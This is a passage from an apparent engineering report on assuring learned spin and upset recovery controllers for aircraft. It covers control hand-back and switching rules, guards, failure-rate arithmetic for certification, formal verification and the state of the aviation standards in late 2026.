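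A stored plan is also a fixed list of commands, which the system follows without correcting for errors. Suppose a plan stops a yaw rate of 84 degrees per second by holding the rudder over for a set time. If the real rudder is 10% weaker than the simulated one, the aircraft is still turning at about 8 degrees per second when the plan centres the rudder. Mehmood and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in a study of robots, where small errors in measured speed made the range of possible positions grow steadily along the plan.

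Feedback can shrink such errors. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), a recovery controller steers the vehicle back towards a reference path, and the theory guarantees that the deviation shrinks exponentially after a single switch. The method worked on quadcopters flying fast past an obstacle of uncertain size. But the guarantee again depends on the starting state, which must be inside a certified region around the recovery path at the switch.

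The method therefore suits a learned manoeuvre that starts in flight conditions the model describes well, such as pulling out of a dive before the wing stalls. In a spin, the guarantee would not hold, but the in-flight check would still be useful. If the learned recovery hits the ground in simulation and the conventional one does not, that is a good reason not to switch.

### Handing control back

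In the original Simplex design, a controller that lost authority stayed disconnected until someone re-enabled it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added rules for returning control automatically. In this design, a neural network normally has control, with a verified controller as backup. Under one rule, the system simulates the network's next several steps and returns control to it if those steps would not trigger another takeover. Under the other, simpler rule, the system returns control once the vehicle is far enough from the boundary that triggers a takeover.

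Their wheeled rover uses the simpler rule. It needs 0.2 metres to brake from its top speed of 0.8 metres per second. Adding a safety distance of 0.2 metres and a small allowance for blind spots gives a threshold of 0.41 metres, and the verified controller takes over when an obstacle is closer than that. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The difference is the distance the rover can cover in five time steps, so a new takeover cannot follow immediately.

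Phan and colleagues stress that the choice of hand-back rule does not affect safety. For the same reason, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a rule of thumb, handing control back only if the safety margin would last more than a set number of steps at its present rate of change. Both designs can use a loose rule because a verified controller is ready to take over again if the hand-back was premature.

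With the roles reversed, that protection is gone. If conventional control loses the aircraft again, only the learned controller can take over, and it has less height in which to recover than it had the first time. In the spin of the F-18 model, the aircraft would lose about 2,100 feet during ten seconds of failed hand-back. The hand-back rule is therefore as much a part of the safety case as the trigger. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* requires a separate certified condition before control returns to the normal mode.

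Phan and colleagues' simulation rule is a good starting point for that condition. The computer would simulate several seconds of flight under the conventional law, starting from the aircraft's present state, and hand back control only if the simulated aircraft stayed well inside the normal range. The simulation would have to include the law's accumulated totals and estimates, since faulty estimates contributed to PX4's failures after the wall impacts.

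A rule that switches too readily can also make control alternate rapidly between the two controllers. Suppose the learned controller takes over above an angle of attack of 20 degrees and hands back below it. A one-degree sensor error can then cause repeated switches while the angle stays near 20 degrees. A gap between the two thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis, prevents this. If the hand-back threshold is 15 degrees, the error alone cannot move the reading from one threshold to the other.

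Frequent switching can destabilise an aircraft even if both controllers are stable on their own. Suppose each controller lets an error grow by 20% in its first half-second before reducing it. If control changes hands every half-second, the error grows sixfold in five seconds because neither controller stays in charge long enough to reduce it. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires a minimum dwell time, during which the backup must stay in charge before control returns. In the reversed arrangement, where the learned controller is the backup, the dwell time should apply only to the learned controller. A minimum time under conventional control after a hand-back would prevent the learned controller from taking over again if its first rescue had failed.

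The transfer should be smooth. Like Guardrails on the X-62A, *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) mixes the two controllers' commands instead of switching abruptly. Mixing is unsuitable at the start of a spin recovery, but afterwards both controllers should have roughly the same goal. Blending their commands over one second then turns a sudden 10-degree elevator movement into a gradual one.

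Engineers who have access to the conventional law can do better by removing the jump at its source. Suppose the law's command $u$ is the sum of a response to the present error $e$ and an accumulated total $I$:

$$u=Ke+I$$

If the learned controller holds the elevator at -4 degrees at hand-back and $Ke$ is 1 degree, the computer sets $I$ to -5. The law's first command is then also -4, and the elevator does not move. The computer can also keep adjusting $I$ throughout the manoeuvre to prevent integrator windup. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) finds that with a good scheme of this kind, limits on the frequency of switching are usually unnecessary. That finding comes from simulated process control, where switching back and forth is much less dangerous than in an aircraft near the ground.

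### A second guard during the manoeuvre

After the learned controller takes over, a second guard can check its commands before they reach the control surfaces. An ordinary guard would stop the recovery. For example, it might limit the angle of attack to 20 degrees, but the spinning aircraft is already at 71, and no command can bring it below 20 immediately. The guard can fully enforce only limits that the aircraft still meets at takeover and does not have to exceed to recover.

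| Limit | At the start of a spin recovery | What the guard can do |
|---|---|---|
| Travel and speed of the control surfaces | Met | Enforce throughout |
| Load factor | Met, at about 1 g in a steady fall | Enforce throughout, mainly for the pull-out |
| Angle of attack | Far exceeded | Enforce once the wing is flying again |
| Rate of rotation | Far exceeded | Check that it falls over several seconds |
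| Bank | May be exceeded | Leave alone, since the recovery may need to roll inverted |

The limit on angle of attack becomes important late in the recovery. After the rotation stops, the aircraft is usually diving, and a controller that pulls up too hard can stall it again. A guard that enforces the limit only once the angle has dropped safely below the stall angle would prevent this without hindering the earlier part of the recovery.

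Even a limit that the aircraft meets can prevent a recovery. In the 45-degree dive at the start of this section, pulling 5 g instead of 4 would reduce the height loss from 214 metres to about 162. A guard that held the aircraft to 4 g would therefore fly it into the ground from 190 metres, when pulling 5 g would have saved it. The guard should allow the harder pull if the limit protects the pilot's comfort, but not if the wings would break at 5 g. Designers therefore have to rank the limits in advance, as the designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements.

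Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, propose that when the guard rejects a command, it should tell the learned system which limits it broke and let it try again. If the new command passes, the vehicle uses it. Otherwise, a verified safe action takes over. They tested this on simulated cars heading for a stationary obstacle that the learned system had missed. A plain override stops the car, but with a second attempt, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs.

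A recovery controller has time for a second attempt, because a small network can calculate another command within the same time step. But a typical policy has no input for the limits, so it would return the same command again. Bansal and colleagues had this problem with one of their driving systems, which could not accept such constraints, so they had to test the idea on another. Developers would need to add the limits to the network's inputs and vary them during training.

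The last resort in *Synergistic Simplex* is harder to transfer to aircraft. Its proof assumes that the vehicle starts in a state where a verified safe action exists and that this action always leads to another such state. A car can brake, but an aircraft outside the range where conventional control works has no verified action left. The guard can still trim the learned controller's commands to fit the limits, but it has no safe command to replace them with. The standard manual spin recovery might be the best available substitute on aircraft for which test pilots have shown that it works.

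Another result from the same work does apply here. Bansal and colleagues examined when a guard can use information from the learned system without weakening its guarantee. The guard may use information from functions that are independent of the one it protects against, but not from functions that feed into that one, because a single fault could then mislead both the guard and the function it protects against. So if a neural network estimates the angle of attack for the recovery controller, the guard needs an estimate from another source.

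Developers also have to decide what happens during training when the network issues a dangerous command. Phan and colleagues compared two methods on the task of keeping a simulated pendulum upright. In one, a filter replaced each dangerous command with a safe one, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a large penalty for the dangerous command, and the trial ended safely. They then tested each policy from 1,000 random starts without replacing any of its commands. The policies trained behind the filter issued a dangerous command in every trial, after about 15 steps on average. Those trained with penalties never did so in 500 steps. Developers who train a recovery network behind a guard should therefore penalize it whenever the guard steps in, or the network may come to depend on the guard for every recovery.

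## Showing that the whole aircraft is safe enough

Civil aviation expresses "safe enough" as a number. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely. It must be so unlikely that it is not expected to occur during the service life of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, convert this requirement into a rate. The aircraft of a modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights in total, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the rate of such failures must be no higher than about one per billion flight hours, or $10^{-9}$ per hour.

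No feasible test programme can demonstrate such a rate. Suppose a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, and the engineers know nothing else about it. If they treated all failure rates as equally plausible beforehand, the chance of another $m$ hours without a failure is

$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

When $m$ equals $n$, the chance is one half, which matches the rule of thumb that Bloomfield and Rushby use. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, engineers would therefore first need a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running day and night, this would take more than a century. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $10^{-9}$ per hour would take three billion failure-free hours.

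### What engineers know before the first test

Airliners meet the target because their engineers do much more than test them. They list the hazards, write requirements that prevent them, and check the specification against the requirements and the code against the specification. They also show that any code that doesn't trace to a requirement is harmless. This work gives them confidence, before the first test, that the system contains no dangerous faults.

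With that confidence, each hour of testing counts for more. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who are 95% confident that a system has no faults can test it for $n$ hours without a failure and expect about $10n$ more. A simplified calculation shows why. Let $\theta$ be the confidence that the system has no faults, and let $x$ be the chance that a faulty system would survive the test. After a failure-free test, the chance of another $10n$ hours without a failure is

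$$\frac{\theta+(1-\theta)x^{11}}{\theta+(1-\theta)x}$$

Nobody knows $x$, so the engineers assume the least favourable value. With $\theta=0.95$, the chance is still at least 96%. The engineers who knew nothing about the design got a chance of only one in eleven from the same test.

The amount of evidence can also grow with the fleet. In the first year only a few aircraft are flying, so the engineers might need confidence in 100,000 failure-free hours, for which 10,000 hours of testing are enough. Experience from the first year then supports confidence in the second, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the earliest users bear more risk under this scheme. They also accept Koopman's objection that the scheme is unsound if it rests on tests and experience alone, without justified confidence in the design.

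A learned controller lacks that justified confidence, because its developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the understanding needed for such confidence infeasible at present for machine learning. If engineers are only 50% confident that a system has no faults, the chance that the formula guarantees falls from 96% to 60%, and at 10% confidence it falls to about 16%. For many recovery controllers $\theta$ is zero, because their developers have already seen them fail, and the formula then guarantees nothing. The quadcopter network that Zhao and colleagues trained, for example, failed in 5% of simulated episodes.

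Repairs also provide less assurance for a learned controller than for an airliner. Engineers correct the faults that incidents expose in airliners, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which these corrections make a fleet significantly safer over time, even if some are imperfect. Retraining a network to fix one recovery can change how it flies others, so the failure-free hours from before the repair may no longer count as evidence of safety.

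### Weighing aircraft saved against aircraft lost

A recovery controller can fail far more often than once per billion uses, because it seldom has to act. The relevant rate is how often the whole aircraft is lost, and it depends on five quantities:

- $u$ is the hourly rate of states that conventional control cannot handle.
- $d$ is the chance that the monitor detects such a state in time.
- $s$ is the chance that the learned controller then recovers the aircraft.
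- $f$ is the hourly rate of false takeovers.
- $h$ is the chance that a false takeover destroys the aircraft.

Without the learned controller, the loss rate is $u$. With it, the loss rate is

$$u(1-ds)+fh$$

The first term covers upsets that the monitor misses or the controller fails to correct, and the second covers aircraft that were in no danger until the system took over. The learned controller therefore reduces losses only if $uds$ is greater than $fh$.

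Suppose $u=10^{-7}$, $d=0.95$, $s=0.9$ and $f=10^{-5}$. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a learned recovery. The table gives the number of aircraft lost per billion flight hours for different values of $h$.

| Chance that a false takeover destroys the aircraft ($h$) | Lost in upsets | Lost in false takeovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned controller | 100 | 0 | 100 |
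| 0.01% | 14.5 | 1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1% | 14.5 | 10 | 24.5 |
| 0.855% | 14.5 | 85.5 | 100 |
| 5% | 14.5 | 500 | 514.5 |

The system breaks even when $h$ is just under 0.9%. But a regulator could reasonably set a stricter limit, because the aircraft in the third column were flying normally until the new equipment took over. If that equipment has to meet the civil target on its own, $fh$ can be at most $10^{-9}$ and $h$ at most $10^{-4}$. Under this rule, a system that saved 85 aircraft and destroyed two would be unacceptable. The designers of Auto GCAS made a similar choice when they ranked doing no harm above preventing collisions.

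Reducing false takeovers can save more aircraft than improving the learned manoeuvre. At $h=0.5\%$, false takeovers destroy 50 aircraft per billion hours. Halving their rate would save 25, while raising the recovery rate from 90% to 99% would save about nine.

The safer the aircraft already is, the harder the addition is to justify. If $u$ were $10^{-9}$ instead of $10^{-7}$, the break-even value of $h$ would also fall by a factor of 100, to less than one in 10,000. A learned recovery is therefore most likely to improve overall safety on aircraft that get into upsets often, such as trainers, fighters and small drones.

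The formula also assumes that every aircraft that conventional control cannot handle is lost. If a pilot would instead have recovered a fraction $p$ of them, and the takeover replaces the pilot's attempt, the benefit falls from $uds$ to $ud(s-p)$. With $p=0.5$, the break-even value of $h$ is 0.38%. With $p=0.9$, the benefit disappears, because the network recovers no more aircraft than the pilot would.

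### Turning the balance into tests

The $3/N$ rule from the Hürjet section is accurate enough when failures are rare. For smaller samples, the exact rule is that $N$ trials without a failure support a failure rate below $q$, at 95% confidence, if $(1-q)^N$ is at most 0.05.

| Claim to support | Evidence needed if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|
| $s$ is at least 0.9 | 29 recoveries |
| $d$ is at least 0.95 | 59 upsets detected in time |
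| $h$ is below the break-even value | About 350 harmless false takeovers |
| $h$ is at most $10^{-4}$ | About 30,000 harmless false takeovers |
| $f$ is at most $10^{-5}$ per hour | About 300,000 flight hours without a false takeover |

A single failure raises the first number from 29 to 46. Combining the claims also lowers confidence. If engineers are 95% sure of each of the four claims, the chance that all four hold could be as low as 80%.

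Researchers have focused mostly on the recovery rate, which takes the fewest tests to demonstrate. Showing that the system does little harm takes thousands of times more tests, and none of the learned recoveries in the earlier sections has a measured $h$.

Engineers can measure $f$ without risk by running the monitor on ordinary flights with the switch disconnected and recording when it would have taken over. A hundred aircraft, each flying 500 hours a year, would collect 300,000 hours in six years. To measure $h$, engineers can force takeovers in a simulator, where 30,000 runs are practical, and repeat a few of them in real aircraft at a safe height.

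These numbers are valid only if the trials represent real operation. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this is very demanding even for a target as modest as one failure in a thousand. Engineers must know how often each situation occurs in service and draw their tests at random in those proportions. The test equipment must reproduce the real environment, and the method for judging each result must be correct. Engineers also need reasons to believe that future flights will resemble past ones.

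Nearly all of this is difficult for upsets, because they are rare and nobody knows exactly how often each kind occurs. Suppose a controller always recovers from ordinary stalls but from only half of flat spins. If one test in ten is a flat spin, the controller has a 95% chance of passing each test and a 23% chance of passing 29 in a row. If half the upsets in service are flat spins, its success rate there is 75%, even though the 29 passes appeared to support a rate of at least 90%. More tests in the same proportions would not correct the estimate. Engineers can report a separate success rate for each kind of upset, but they need 29 successes for each kind and still have to guess the proportions.

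Forced takeovers in a simulator can be just as misleading if the sensors are healthy, because the learned controller has correct information about the aircraft. A real false takeover may happen because a sensor has failed, as in the MCAS accidents, and the controller may then fly using the same false reading. The tests therefore have to include the faults that would cause false takeovers.

### What a mathematical proof can add

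Formal verification proves a statement about every state in a range, whereas a test checks one state at a time. For a network, the statement is usually a bound on the output, for example that the elevator command stays below five degrees for all sensor readings within given limits.

Many networks consist of units that output zero when their weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. A very small network of this kind might compute

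$$y=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$$

for $x$ between 0 and 2. A quick method bounds each part separately. The first part lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that $y$ lies between -1 and 2. A more careful method splits the range at $x=1$. Below that point $y$ equals $x$, and above it $y$ is exactly 1, so the true range is 0 to 1.

Each unit can double the number of cases. If the Hürjet network's 128 units are of this kind, there could be up to $2^{128}$ cases, or about $3\times10^{38}$. Verification programs can usually rule out most of these without examining them one by one. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) report in *Bridging the Gap* that the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the problem on many benchmarks, but exponentially in the worst case. They judged direct verification of neural controllers still immature. In their 2025 revision,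 Bloomfield and Rushby describe proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative.

A limit on a single command is also much weaker than a proof that the aircraft recovers. For that proof, the program has to combine the network with the equations of motion and follow every possible path step by step, usually enclosing the possible states at each step in a region slightly larger than they occupy. The HARV network issues 100 commands a second, so a ten-second recovery has 1,000 steps. If the enclosure widened the region by just 1% per step, the region would end up about 21,000 times too wide, and the proof would fail even if the controller worked. A successful proof would still apply only to the equations, which are least accurate in a spin.

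Formal verification is therefore more useful for showing that a false takeover is harmless than for showing that a recovery works. The equations are accurate in level cruise, so engineers might prove that the network's first few commands there are always gentle. Such a proof could give them some of the prior confidence that a learned controller otherwise lacks, and they could then need fewer forced takeovers. It would not cover a sensor fault that looks like a spin, because the network has to command full rudder in a real spin and will do the same in cruise if its inputs are identical.

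### Who should have final authority

Bloomfield and Rushby argue for trusting learned components as little as possible and surrounding each one with simpler guards. A guard may itself use learning, for instance to recognise other vehicles, but then a simpler guard has to monitor it, and the chain should end in conventionally designed and assured components. This reasoning is especially strong for a last resort, which should be the component that engineers understand best because, unlike the others, it has nothing behind it to limit the damage, and the aircraft is lost if it fails.

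Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) state the principle more bluntly in *GURU*. An AI may find a safe action faster than any human, they write, but "it must never decide what counts as safe". They add that a network's own confidence cannot replace an independent check, because the network can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never encountered. An upset is quite likely to be such a condition. They work for the company that built the system they describe, and their strongest results concern engineering simulations and space operations, so their paper supports the principle mainly by argument.

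Defenders of this view can also point to the F-18 model, where a conventional controller stopped the spin too. Engineers could work on making that controller faster instead of assuring a network. And once a learned controller is on board as a last resort, a manufacturer may be tempted to rely on it and do less to keep the aircraft out of upsets.

The opposing view is that a learned controller should be judged against what happens if nothing takes over. If the aircraft is otherwise certain to crash, a controller that recovers it even one time in ten is an improvement, and one that recovers it half the time is a large improvement. Similarly, an air force that refused to install ejection seats until they never failed would lose more pilots than one that accepted an imperfect seat. Waiting for better assurance also means more deaths. In the illustration above, the learned controller could save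 up to 85 aircraft every billion flight hours.

Supporters can add that ASTM already allows a human to serve as the recovery function, even though nobody can assure a human in the same way. In a September 2026 paper for aviation directors, EASA (2026) wrote that some uses of AI bring safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve.

The argument for the learned recovery is convincing when the aircraft would otherwise be lost, and the switch has to establish that each time. With the illustrative figures, warranted takeovers occur at a rate of $ud=9.5\times10^{-8}$ per hour and false ones at $10^{-5}$, so fewer than one takeover in 100 would involve an aircraft that conventional control could not save. In the rest, the aircraft would have flown on normally without the learned controller. Ejection seats are acceptable partly because they almost never fire on their own. For half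 the takeovers to be warranted, the switch could make only about one false takeover in ten million hours, and the quadcopter monitor makes mistakes far more often than that.

The two views conflict less once engineers assess harm and benefit separately. An engineer who gives the network no credit assumes that it never recovers the aircraft ($s=0$) and that every false takeover is fatal ($h=1$). The system then meets the civil target only if the switch makes at most one false takeover in a billion hours. This requirement is severe, but engineers can design and analyse the switch by conventional methods. If evidence later shows that only one false takeover in 10,000 is fatal, the switch may make one false takeover in 100,000 hours.

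A conventionally assured switch is therefore necessary on both views. To show a benefit as well, engineers have to give the network some credit. The case for doing so is strong only when neither a better conventional controller nor the pilot would be likely to save the aircraft from an upset.

### What the rules allow in late 2026

The main standards and regulatory texts differ in status, and several are still drafts.

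| Text | Status in late 2026 | Can a learned function be the recovery function? |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | Published in 2021 | Only if engineers have assured it |
| Machine-learning autopilot appendix to F3269-21 | Optional example | The example does not do this; the learned autopilot is the function under guard |
| MIL-HDBK-516C | US military airworthiness criteria | No ban reported, but a network can hardly meet two of the criteria directly |
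| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal from November 2025 | Unsettled |
| EASA's AI Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 | Unsettled |
| FAA's 2024 AI framework | Roadmap | No provision reported |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Unsettled |

ASTM wrote F3269-21 for unmanned aircraft, though it says that parts may apply to crewed ones. The standard requires a recovery function to be "assured", meaning that there is enough evidence that it was developed with acceptable rigour. The rules for recovery functions do not mention machine learning, so a neural network could qualify in principle. However, ASTM lists machine learning among the reasons why a function may lack such evidence and need a guard.

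Spin recovery has another problem under this standard. The designer has to set bounds within which the aircraft is safe, and the system has failed if the recovery function doesn't keep the aircraft inside them. If spins are outside the bounds, the system has already failed when the spin recovery begins. Otherwise, the designer has to set bounds wide enough to include spins and show that the learned controller can keep the aircraft within them.

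The appendix on a machine-learning autopilot follows the usual arrangement. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, describe a draft of the appendix by a software specialist at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The autopilot keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, an assured recovery function takes over. The pilot is a second backup and can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke.

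Nagarajan and colleagues also explain that if the guarded function would normally need level A, engineers must develop its guards (the monitor, the switch and the recovery function) to level A too. This appears to conflict with the guidance that Fenn and colleagues reported, which allows a level C backup for a level A main function. The difference is probably because engineers have assured the main function in Fenn's case but not in ASTM's, where the backup has to provide all the assurance. The reversed arrangement resembles Fenn's case because conventional control can be level A, so a developer could argue for level C for the learned recovery. That would be a substantial concession, but even at level C, engineers are expected to derive a function's behaviour from requirements, which is hard to do for a network.

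The US military's criteria, in MIL-HDBK-516C, raise the same difficulty. Rowanhill and colleagues find that the handbook assumes engineers can verify a control function directly, as they can for simple linear laws. They identify two criteria as impractical for a complex neural controller. Criterion 14.3.3 requires engineers to evaluate the software to eliminate hazardous events, and criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying every function.

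Their solution is to place a verified filter after the network. The filter passes safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones as little as possible. Engineers then submit an assurance argument, a structured case that breaks a claim such as "the output is always safe" into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. The filter satisfies 14.3.3 only for the hazards it prevents. In a spin, it would also share the weakness of the second guard in the previous section, because it can enforce only limits the aircraft still meets.

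Developers can build assurance arguments for reinforcement learning itself. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing assurance method for machine learning to reinforcement learning and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision. The method organises the evidence, but developers still have to supply it. A wheeled vehicle, unlike an aircraft in flight, can also usually stop when something goes wrong.

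In Europe, EASA's NPA 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each field of aviation. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent work includes only NPA 2025-07.

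The other draft, Proposed Issue 03 of the AI Concept Paper, is more relevant to learned recovery. EASA published it on 3 June 2026. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on advanced automation, which EASA calls Level 3 and defines as systems that operate with little or no human intervention. A pilot-activated recovery like the Hürjet's would probably be Level 2, where the system acts under human oversight. A recovery that has to save an unconscious pilot would more likely be Level 3, so the new guidance would cover both its training method and its level of automation.

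Neither EASA's announcement of the draft nor its September paper mentions recovery functions. The paper's general principles could support either side. One principle is that introducing AI must not lower safety expectations, which favours a strict limit on false takeovers. Another is that the assurance effort should match the risk and the degree of reliance on the system, which favours less demanding evidence for a controller that acts only when the aircraft would otherwise be lost. EASA also suggests that regulators ask whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, which are the main conditions in a spin recovery.

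Grosvenor and colleagues cite the FAA's 2024 framework for the agency's position. They read it, along with EASA's guidance and the draft SAE/EUROCAE standard, as placing a learned component under an independent monitor, within hard limits and under human supervision. This is the usual arrangement, and they report no provision for the reverse, in which a learned controller takes over from a conventional one. The FAA was similarly cautious with its own first use of AI, an airspace management system that it put into service in September 2026. Human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

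The standard developers most need is still unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main document, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were still aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* listed it as a draft due on 31 December.

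The standard may not settle the question for learned recoveries even when it appears. The committee is preparing a separate report on reinforcement learning, including an analysis of gaps in the standard, with a target date of 30 June 2027. Until then, a developer who wants to certify a learned spin recovery will probably have to agree with the regulator, case by case, on what evidence is sufficient.
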